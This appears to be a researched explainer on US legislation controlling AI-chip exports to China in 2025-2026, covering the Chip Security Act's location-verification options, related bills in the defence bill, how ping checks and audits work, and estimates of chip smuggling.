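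The recorded count is almost certainly right. The action log in The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* lists the result as "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", the form Congress uses when each member answers by name. The report of a voice vote appeared shortly after 4 p.m. the same day. It may describe an earlier vote, since committees sometimes take a voice vote on a bill and a recorded one later in the meeting. The committee's own statement gives no count.

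The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of a bill once a committee approves it. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 1 May, put the cost to the government at $12 million through 2031. Nearly all of that would pay for the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at BIS to write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The office also expected BIS to deny more licences if the bill became law. The estimate removed cost to the taxpayer as a serious objection, but it did not include the full cost to chipmakers, because the law on such estimates does not count conditions on an export licence as a federal mandate.

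### The MATCH Act and the April package

The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170 in the House, S. 4281 in the Senate), from Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner and Senator Ricketts, deals with the machines China needs to make its own chips, which limits on chip sales don't address. Some of the most important machines come from allied countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the scanners that print circuits onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential tools. If those companies can sell what American firms may not, China can still equip its factories.

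The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026. Under that version, the Commerce and State Departments would identify which machines and parts China cannot easily replace, and which Chinese factories make advanced chips. The bill aimed to prohibit sales of the most essential equipment to China and other countries of concern, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The United States would press its allies to adopt the same limits.

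The committee approved 21 other bills that day. In House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), it called the meeting the largest significant markup of export-control bills in the history of Congress. Several of the bills would strengthen BIS's ability to enforce rules that already existed:

- H.R. 6322 would pay whistleblowers who report export violations.
- H.R. 8202 would give prosecutors ten years to bring a case.
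- H.R. 5853 would raise civil penalties.
- H.R. 4505 would station more of BIS's export control officers abroad.

One bill, H.R. 8283, dealt with models. It would authorise sanctions against foreign adversaries who extract the abilities of closed American models. The bill would punish theft, whereas the diffusion rule's controls on weights, which addressed a related concern, would have required developers to get a licence for their own transfers.

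The package also included H.R. 6996, which would help American companies export AI systems and hardware, and H.R. 8289, which would speed up licence decisions. The committee thus wanted tighter controls on China and easier sales to almost all other countries, including those in the diffusion rule's middle group, which the rule had not offered easier sales.

### Rented chips, again

Lawler had reintroduced the Remote Access Security Act as H.R. 2683. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, nine days before the committee vote on the OVERWATCH Act. As in 2024, the bill went to the Senate, which had not passed it by early December.

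The bill's supporters saw a gap in any rule limited to chip sales to China. A Chinese developer could rent the example cluster's 30,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months and download the weights without the chips ever entering China.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing powers to issue an interim rule on rented computing. Lau and colleagues date the rule to the 16th, while a Reuters story in The Standard dates the announcement to the 17th. According to Reuters, the rule restricts advanced chips bound for Southeast Asia, including Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies had been renting them. Eastland called the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters large enough to train advanced models.

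If Reuters' description is complete, the department was controlling the export of chips to data centres, which the 2018 Act clearly allows, to influence who could rent them afterwards. That approach would do less about data centres that already had their chips. Lawler's bill would let BIS regulate rentals directly, including those of hardware that left the United States years ago. An interim rule is also easy to withdraw, as the diffusion rule was.

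Congress then began to address remote access in the OVERWATCH Act. On 9 November, Mast revealed that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Republican Senator Dave McCormick also backed similar language. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three bills that leaders later approved for the defence bill, but part of its purpose may become law through the OVERWATCH Act.

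### The defence bill of 2026

Banks and Warren had led the campaign for GAIN AI, and in 2026 they used the same route, the annual defence bill, for the OVERWATCH Act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal year 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 12 June, MeriTalk reported.

The bill stalled almost at once in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's overall cost, not to the chip measures. The next day, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item on the senator's website, the manager's amendment was due to include the OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble before the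 floor debate. Inclusion suggested that the three acts had broad support among senior senators, but the Senate had still not agreed to debate the bill.

The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, mostly along party lines (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate seems not to have passed one by 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, an American Enterprise Institute analysis (Cooper and Burke, 2026), compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that "the Senate's version" contained all three chip bills, but the full Senate had not necessarily voted for them. In several recent years, negotiators have settled the final defence bill informally from a House-passed text and a Senate draft.

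The chip measures could still have been dropped, as GAIN AI was. In late September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get Congress to remove them, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies were most concerned about the OVERWATCH Act and wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. The administration had taken no public position.

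Two events in November changed the timing. Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that starts on 3 January 2027, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they held the majority. A controversy over Nvidia's relations with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, also put the issue in the news as the final negotiations began. By then, the three bills had already received committee votes and been included in the Senate package, so the controversy was not the reason they got that far.

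Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 9 November that he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson also supported adding chip restrictions. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. As of 11 November, Trump had not endorsed any of the three bills, though administration officials had offered technical comments on the MATCH Act.

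The last approval the sponsors needed came from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 4 December Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Scott had agreed the day before to include all three measures. House and Senate leaders had already approved them. She also reported that the bills had changed little.

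One of those changes favoured equipment makers. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines they had already sold to Chinese factories, but the new version would allow it with American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so the effect would depend largely on how often BIS granted that permission. The act would also give American officials time to negotiate with allied governments before the administration had to impose controls on foreign companies. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, which gives some idea of the Dutch government's stake in those negotiations.

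### Eighteen months, two years or permanently?

Reports disagree about how long the OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips, mainly because they describe different versions. The text that the House committee approved in January 2026 would have banned sales for two years. The version for the Senate manager's amendment in July shortened the ban to 18 months. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers had circulated revised language for the defence bill in November, which would have made the ban permanent and extended it to remote access. Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months on 4 December.

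Eastland's figure is the best guide to the final bill because her account is the latest and describes the version Scott had approved. "At least" leaves room for an extension, and only the published text can show who would decide on one. If the period starts when the President signs the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, seven months before Trump's term does. A two-year ban would end a few weeks before the next inauguration, and a permanent one would bind later presidents until Congress changed the law.

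Even the shortest version would bar BIS for 18 months from relaxing its policy on Blackwell chips on its own, as it had done for the H200.

### Where the bills stood on 4 December 2026

Each measure had reached a different point, counting both its votes as a separate bill and its place in a defence bill:

| Measure | Votes | Status as of 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act, H.R. 8315 | House Foreign Affairs, 43–3, 22 May 2024 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
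| Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152 | Passed the House, 9 September 2024 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Passed the Senate inside its defence bill, October 2025 | Negotiators removed it in December 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683 | Passed the House, 369–22, 12 January 2026 | Not among the three approved bills; the OVERWATCH Act has related language |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875 | House Foreign Affairs, 42–2, one present, 21 January 2026 | Leaders approved it for the defence bill |
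| Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 | House Foreign Affairs, 42–0, 26 March 2026 | Leaders approved it for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act, H.R. 8170 and S. 4281 | House Foreign Affairs approved it, 22 April 2026 | Leaders approved it for the defence bill |

The negotiators had not published the final defence bill when Eastland wrote, although she expected it within days. Until they do, descriptions of the three measures depend on people who have seen the drafts. Both chambers then have to pass the same text. Leaders were also considering combining the defence bill with one to fund the government, according to an early December Common Dreams article, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Combining them could win votes from members who dislike one bill but need the other, but it could also delay the chip measures until a budget dispute is settled.

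Trump would then have to sign the bill. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which makes the ban easier for him to accept than the review of H200 licences. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so as of 4 December the three measures were far more likely to become law than at any earlier point. If the bill fails, the measures lapse on 3 January 2027 and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

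## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether anyone has smuggled exported AI chips to China or another prohibited country. The bills that Cotton and Huizenga introduced in May 2025 called for location verification on each chip within 180 days. By 2026 the deadline was a year, and regular visits by an auditor could satisfy the requirement.

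### From location checks to a choice of methods

Cotton introduced S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. H.R. 3447 followed in the House a week later, with the same definitions and deadline. The House bill initially had four sponsors from each party, including Huizenga, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, and Ted Lieu, who later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act.

Both bills defined a chip security mechanism broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. But their main requirement was that, before a covered chip went abroad, it be "outfitted" with a mechanism that verified its location. In July 2025 the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text, changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", so the mechanism no longer had to be part of the chip.

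That draft also listed acceptable mechanisms, and the list survived in later versions. In the version Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), it reads roughly as follows:

- **Audits.** Someone regularly visits the approved site and counts the chips.
- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable regularly confirms that it can account for all the chips. An American company would have to certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal.
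- **Ping checks.** Software or firmware on the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, which uses them to check the location.
- **Other methods.** Commerce can accept anything that it decides will show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

One of these would be enough. Commerce would choose, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

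The committee version of March 2026 also changed what the mechanism has to show. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". The June amendment keeps this test and defines those destinations as countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. A mechanism could therefore satisfy the Act by showing that a chip is not in any of these countries, without revealing exactly where it is.

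Huizenga wrote his August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for the previous defence bill. Its provisions fall about halfway between those of the original bills and those of the 2026 texts.

| Subject | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered products | Export classes 3A090 and 4A090, and related entries | Similar, but only products marketed for AI data centres | June: 3A090, 4A090 and similar data-centre products, but not central processors or network-switch chips |
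| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any that verify location | Audits, company certifications, ping checks or others | The same four options; June also allows attestations from non-American organisations that Commerce trusts |
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
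| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Same | March: the rule must require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion. June: the rule may require one |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Power to require further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it judges appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
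| Privacy and security limits | Commerce must prioritise confidentiality in later mechanisms | Adds cybersecurity, and no instruction to require kill switches | June: similar, with more on foreign privacy laws |
| Waiver | None | After Commerce extends controls to foreign-made chips, with 7 days' notice to Congress | June: after findings on competitiveness and national security, with 30 days' notice |

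The version in the final defence bill, still unpublished on 4 December 2026, may differ from the June amendment.

### Chips, companies and dates

Every version would cover the example chip. The May 2025 bills relied entirely on export classifications, which include some chips that are fast enough for AI but sold for other purposes, so a powerful gaming card could have needed location verification. The later drafts exclude such products, and the June amendment would require Commerce to keep updating its definition so that only data-centre hardware falls under the Act.

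The drafts direct Commerce to impose a requirement on the product rather than on Nvidia directly, and let Commerce decide by regulation which company does the work. From July 2025 the drafts excluded factories that only make chips to another company's design. That would probably leave the designer responsible for a ping check, and the exporter or the data centre's operator responsible for an audit. The June amendment requires Commerce to seek public comment on which kinds of company should have to report.

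Like existing export law, the rule would cover re-exports and changes of user abroad. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would come under the rule if its owner sold it to a neighbour. If it stayed with the same user, the main requirement would probably not apply, although Commerce could still check its ownership and location.

Companies without an export licence would have some duties too. The Congressional Budget Office found that the committee version would require companies that produce, sell or transfer these chips to give Commerce information when asked. It expected companies to have the information already and the total cost to be below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate on private companies as expensive.

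The June amendment sets out the timetable in some detail. If the President signed it on 20 December 2026:

- Commerce would start studying possible mechanisms that day, and report to Congress by 18 July 2027.
- It would publish proposed regulations by 16 September 2027.
- The final rule and the requirement itself would be due by 20 December 2027, which leaves 95 days after the proposal to collect comments and revise it.

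The original bills would have required location verification by 18 June 2027. In all these versions, Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. The extra months would give officials and companies more time to prepare, but a method invented during that time would have to wait for the later studies.

### When a company would have to tell BIS

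Under the original reporting duty, a company with an export licence would have had to report promptly if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. If the chip simply stopped responding, the company could argue that it had no credible information that any of these things had happened.

Under the committee version, that silence could itself lead to a report. The final rule would have to require one whenever a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a destination of concern after the company had reasonable time to check or repair it. This test is better for catching smugglers, because they can be expected to disconnect the chips they steal.

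The wording of the June amendment is almost the same, except that the final rule "may include" the reporting duty. Commerce could therefore require ping checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS when a chip fails one. BIS could ask for the information, but it might not know when to ask. This change could weaken the Act more than any other made between March and June.

### The further mechanisms

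Foster had wanted the bill to do more than track chips. Before it was introduced, he told Reuters that it would also direct regulators to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. That would have been close to the renewable permission Sastry and colleagues described.

S. 1705 would only have required a study of such ideas. Commerce and the Defense Department would have had a year to examine several methods, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works and "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. The senators wanted this information to stop unauthorised use of exported chips, but Shavit needed the same technique to check training runs. Workload verification was the part of the Chip Security Act closest to the safety proposals of 2023.

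Both items were gone by August 2025. The June amendment would still have Commerce study ways to prevent tampering. For each method, Commerce would assess what it would cost, whether it would slow the chips or create new security flaws, and how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. The amendment also allows for "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so officials could look at workloads.

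Any stronger mechanism could be years away. Under the June amendment, the first study would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could then take until December 2030 to require anything the study recommended. The August 2025 draft made the report on the study due a year before the study itself.

### A server in Malaysia

Suppose in March 2028 an American company sells a server containing eight of the example chips to a cloud company in Malaysia. Assume that the June amendment became law on 20 December 2026, that BIS requires a licence for the sale, and that Commerce has chosen ping checks for Malaysia and included the reporting duty in its rule.

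1. The seller applies for a licence, naming the cloud company and its data centre near Kuala Lumpur. BIS approves the application.
2. The chip designer supplies firmware for the ping checks. Commerce may enter the server's location and user in a register, but the Act does not make it keep one.
3. The cloud company installs the server in April. For several months the responses are consistent with a location in Malaysia.
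4. On 1 September the responses stop. The cause could be a broken connection, a firmware fault or a theft. Whoever is responsible for the check has a "reasonable time" to find out, which the amendment does not define in days.
5. If the company still cannot confirm that the server has stayed out of China, it reports to BIS. Officials can ask the seller, the distributor and the cloud company for their records, and may send an export control officer to the site.
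6. The officer finds an empty space in the rack. BIS now has evidence to investigate, but no means under the Act of switching the chips off. Anyone who took part in the diversion could face the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act.

In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling advanced chips to China through countries including Malaysia and Thailand, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

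The outcome would depend considerably on the choice of mechanism. If Commerce had accepted annual audits and the auditor had counted the servers in August, nobody would have had to check again until the following August. The June amendment does not set a minimum number of audits. An attestation from the cloud company might count if Commerce considered the company reliable. It isn't clear whether the continuous-control condition would then apply, because it mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

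The destination also matters. Suppose the server had gone to Thailand and kept responding from there. The May 2025 bills would have required the licence holder to report this, because the server was not at its approved location. Under the June test, the ping check would have confirmed that the server was outside every destination of concern, unless Commerce had added Thailand to the list. The move might still break the licence terms, but the mechanism would not have failed, so the rule need not require a report. If Thailand was only a stop on the way to China, BIS would have lost its early warning.

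### What the Act does not ask

The server could also stay in Kuala Lumpur while a Chinese developer rented it to train a model, and every ping check would succeed. In its first study under the June amendment, Commerce would look for ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion, but the binding requirement covers only diversion.

The Act would also not cover what the server was computing. A hospital analysing scans and a developer training a frontier model would have the same duties. The Act sets no compute threshold because, like the export rules it builds on, it applies to chips individually. If Commerce kept the optional register, it could add up each customer's chips and look for large clusters abroad. Sastry and colleagues had proposed a registry partly for that kind of purpose, but theirs would have been international and compulsory.

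None of the versions covers chips that never leave the United States. The May 2025 bills exclude them in practice because only an export triggers the bills' requirements. The June amendment adds a statement that it does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

The Act also does not ban any sales, and its sponsors hoped it would allow more. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, Senator Tom Cotton said that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology. Under the June amendment, Commerce's first report to Congress would include any recommendations for easing export controls on chips with these mechanisms.

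### Kill switches and privacy

Chip companies and cybersecurity groups worried that the government would put a back door in every exported chip. In response, drafts from July 2025 onward would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which could turn a chip off remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

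The wording means only that the Act itself does not tell Commerce to require kill switches. The June amendment leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged, so whether officials could require a kill switch would depend on those powers. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates this protection by claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

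A similar clause covers cybersecurity. The August 2025 draft would not have directed Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the June amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a location mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities, and the new wording seems to allow a small amount of that risk.

The drafts give general instructions about customer data but set few hard limits. Commerce would have to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in any later mechanisms, and its proposed rules would have to explain how companies could comply in countries that restrict data transfers. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the bill protects privacy because companies only have to detect and report possible diversion, without handing over their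 customers' data. That fairly describes the ping check, but an audit or a government register of users could reveal more, a particular concern for foreign customers that do not want the US government to know how many chips they own.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration had already supported the general idea of location verification. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that Commerce and White House offices work with industry to explore using it on advanced AI chips to keep the chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not recommend that Congress pass a law, and exploring a feature is a much smaller commitment than requiring companies to use it.

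Republican sponsors nevertheless cited the plan often. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill directly supported the plan's recommendations. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said the bill would advance the plan "by implementing location verification". The version the committee approved that day would allow Commerce to implement location verification, but officials could instead rely on audits and attestations and leave the chips unchanged.

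### Objections to the drafting

Laiba Rehman, who wrote the post quoting the committee version, wants stronger rules and says she has no legal training, but her main objections are easy to check against the drafts. She thinks the deadlines are too long, auditors should arrive without warning, and Commerce has too much discretion.

She blames the deadlines on industry pressure, particularly from the Semiconductor Industry Association. That is possible, but the one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, eight months before the association publicly criticized the tracking requirements in March 2026. It called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the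 requirements. If he is right, the year is mostly for writing rules and consulting companies. Rehman points out that Commerce could also finish early, because the Act sets only the latest permitted date.

An auditor under the Chip Security Act would be looking for equipment that ought to be there, so her comparison of audits with nuclear inspections only partly fits. In those inspections, a visit without notice stops people from hiding forbidden equipment. Advance warning of a chip audit could still help a dishonest operator, who might borrow similar servers for the day. Checking serial numbers would make that harder, and Shavit's plan combined such checks with random selection. The drafts require neither, although Commerce could add both in its regulations without another vote in Congress.

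Commerce's discretion is harder to defend in the June amendment than in the committee version. The committee version, in March, applied the main requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment applied it only to the extent consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report. If that report recommended annual audits, Commerce would have met its duty by requiring them. Commerce could also waive any part of the Act, but only if it first found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and did not serve national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

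Huizenga defends this flexibility in general terms, saying that the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology, and that it had benefited from technical help from the administration and comments from industry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a more specific reason for allowing audits: some data centres are deliberately cut off from outside networks and could not answer a ping. That justifies an exception for those sites, but not letting Commerce accept occasional audits everywhere else or leave out the duty to report a missing chip.

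## Can the location of an AI chip be verified?

Software can show that a chip is outside China if the chip is online and close enough to a trusted server. The software times a signal between the two, which gives only a rough distance and does not reveal who is using the chip. Chip companies and supporters of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether this check is practical, whether it would make chips less secure, and whether there is enough smuggling to justify it.

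### How a ping check works

Brass and Aarne describe the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The method uses trusted servers, called landmarks, in known places, and a secret key stored in each chip.

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back at once. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
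3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. Half the elapsed time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance the chip can be from the landmark.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 8 milliseconds, an average of 4 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,200 km away. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 800 km. Shanghai is some 3,800 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there under either limit.

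| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply at the speed of light | Fastest possible reply through a straight fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 9.5 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 25.3 ms | 38 ms |

Real replies take longer because cables make detours and both the network equipment and the chip need time to process the signal. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply, such as one after 40 milliseconds, proves little because it could come from Shanghai or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. The landmark would then have to try again, or a closer one would have to test the chip.

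The check is harder near China's borders. If a data centre is 150 km from the border and the landmark is beside it, only a reply within one millisecond rules out the chip being in China, because a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach the border and return in that time. A worldwide system would need many well-placed landmarks, and Brass and Aarne left where to put them for later work.

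They thought that locating a chip still had unsolved problems, but that an easier test, confirming that the chip is not in a restricted country, was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The 2026 drafts of the Chip Security Act also use this easier test.

A ping check could still detect some moves between permitted countries. Lennart Heim suggested to Brass and Aarne that a sudden change in a chip's usual response time could be a sign that someone had moved it. If the server in Kuala Lumpur had always answered Singapore in about 8 milliseconds and then began taking 20, it might have been moved to Bangkok. A change in the network could also cause the delay, so the delay alone would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the chip had moved.

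### Audits, attestations and satellites

The Act would also accept audits and company attestations. Satellite positioning, which phones use, might seem more obvious than any of these.

| Method | Precision | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | About 10 to 1,000 km | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years, by IAPS's estimate | Chips that are offline |
| On-site audit | The building, and individual chips if the auditor checks serial numbers | Travel and staff time for every visit | Moves between visits |
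| Company attestation | As good as the company's own records | Low, unless the company has to inspect its chips first | False statements and honest mistakes |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 metres in good conditions | Needs receivers that pick up satellite signals inside data centres | Forged signals, and chips with poor reception |

Satellite positioning is the most precise remote method, but the device calculates and reports its own position, and Brass and Aarne warned that the signals are cheap to forge. Internet addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava said it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 374 from the restricted Blackwell generation, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava cautioned that such an address does not prove where the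 hardware is, and that its finding did not establish any export violation.

An auditor can see the hardware, but smugglers can prepare for a visit. A letter from Senator Cotton's office describes smugglers using servers "to fool auditors". An attestation is only as reliable as the records or inspections behind it, so a company could sign a false one in good faith if a customer had deceived it.

### What the CSET study found

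In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation methods such as satellites, network data and pings. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

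The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each what physical inspections and ping checks would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

The result is robust to the assumptions the researchers varied, but the 10 million scenarios are weaker evidence than they sound because they rely on guesses about how smugglers would respond. Nobody has run ping checks against real smugglers on a large scale.

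CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise thought inspections would be especially useful for following up leads. He also thought the cost of getting around location checks would deter some smugglers, but that nobody could know how many.

The researchers recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that met the four criteria. The Chip Security Act would also offer a choice, but its drafts do not hold every option to the same standard. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce could accept an attestation based only on inventory software, one of the methods the researchers found not secure enough. Commerce could fix this by writing the four criteria into its regulations.

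### What a ping check can miss

Feldgoise said that ping checks have serious limitations. The first is that they depend on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, so there would be no key to steal. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

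Brass and Aarne expected a ping check to discourage most smugglers, but thought a technically advanced opponent might still manipulate it. Comparing the responses with a chip registry would make large-scale deception harder. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-resistant hardware, but argues that such hardware would need considerable research. It says that, in the meantime, a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

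Chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot answer at all, so a missing reply may be innocent.

Even a perfect location check would give export officials only part of the information they need. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. In November 2026 a research group called UnemploymentLabs reported strong evidence that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had trained models on Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. The group identified the type of chip from patterns in the models' published weights but could not tell where the chips were, and the developers may have rented them abroad.

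Despite these limits, a check that catches only careless smugglers would still give investigators somewhere to start. Without it, they would know almost nothing about where the chips are. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export.

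### How many chips reach China?

Tavenner wrote that smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but attributed the figure only to "one estimate". The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips for those two years. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 211,000 and almost 1.1 million.

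Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gave a similar estimate of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit that gives faster chips more weight. He estimated the number of chips at 378,000. Tavenner was writing about chips, and Feldgoise mentioned Epoch AI's work in the same interview, so Epoch AI's figure is the better match. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's central estimate is about 660,000.

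Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. In the first, its researchers listed cases from indictments and news reports, allowed for claims that might be false, and then estimated how much smuggling nobody had noticed. Most of the result depends on that last step. For example, 100,000 discovered chips would mean a true total of 125,000 if investigators catch 80% of smuggling, but a million if they catch only 10%. Epoch AI thought 25% was the most likely rate and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

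Epoch AI's second method estimated smuggling from the market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by how many chips each one handles. It drew on an earlier CNAS study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The central estimates from Epoch AI's two methods were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is encouraging, although both methods used some of the same news reports.

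Two alleged schemes account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Prosecutors say people linked to Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment specifically claims that only $510 million worth reached China. Fortune (2026) reported that a co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The company was not a defendant. In the other case, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, whereas Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

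A site visit may not be enough to verify a chip's location. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Nvidia has played down chip diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. By October 2026 the company instead said that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent and that smuggling was "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA.

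That percentage does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because it leaves out any smuggling the courts have not dealt with. The percentage also depends on what the smuggled chips are compared with. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. Even its lowest figure, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would fill nine of the 30,000-chip clusters from the earlier example, though the chips went to many buyers.

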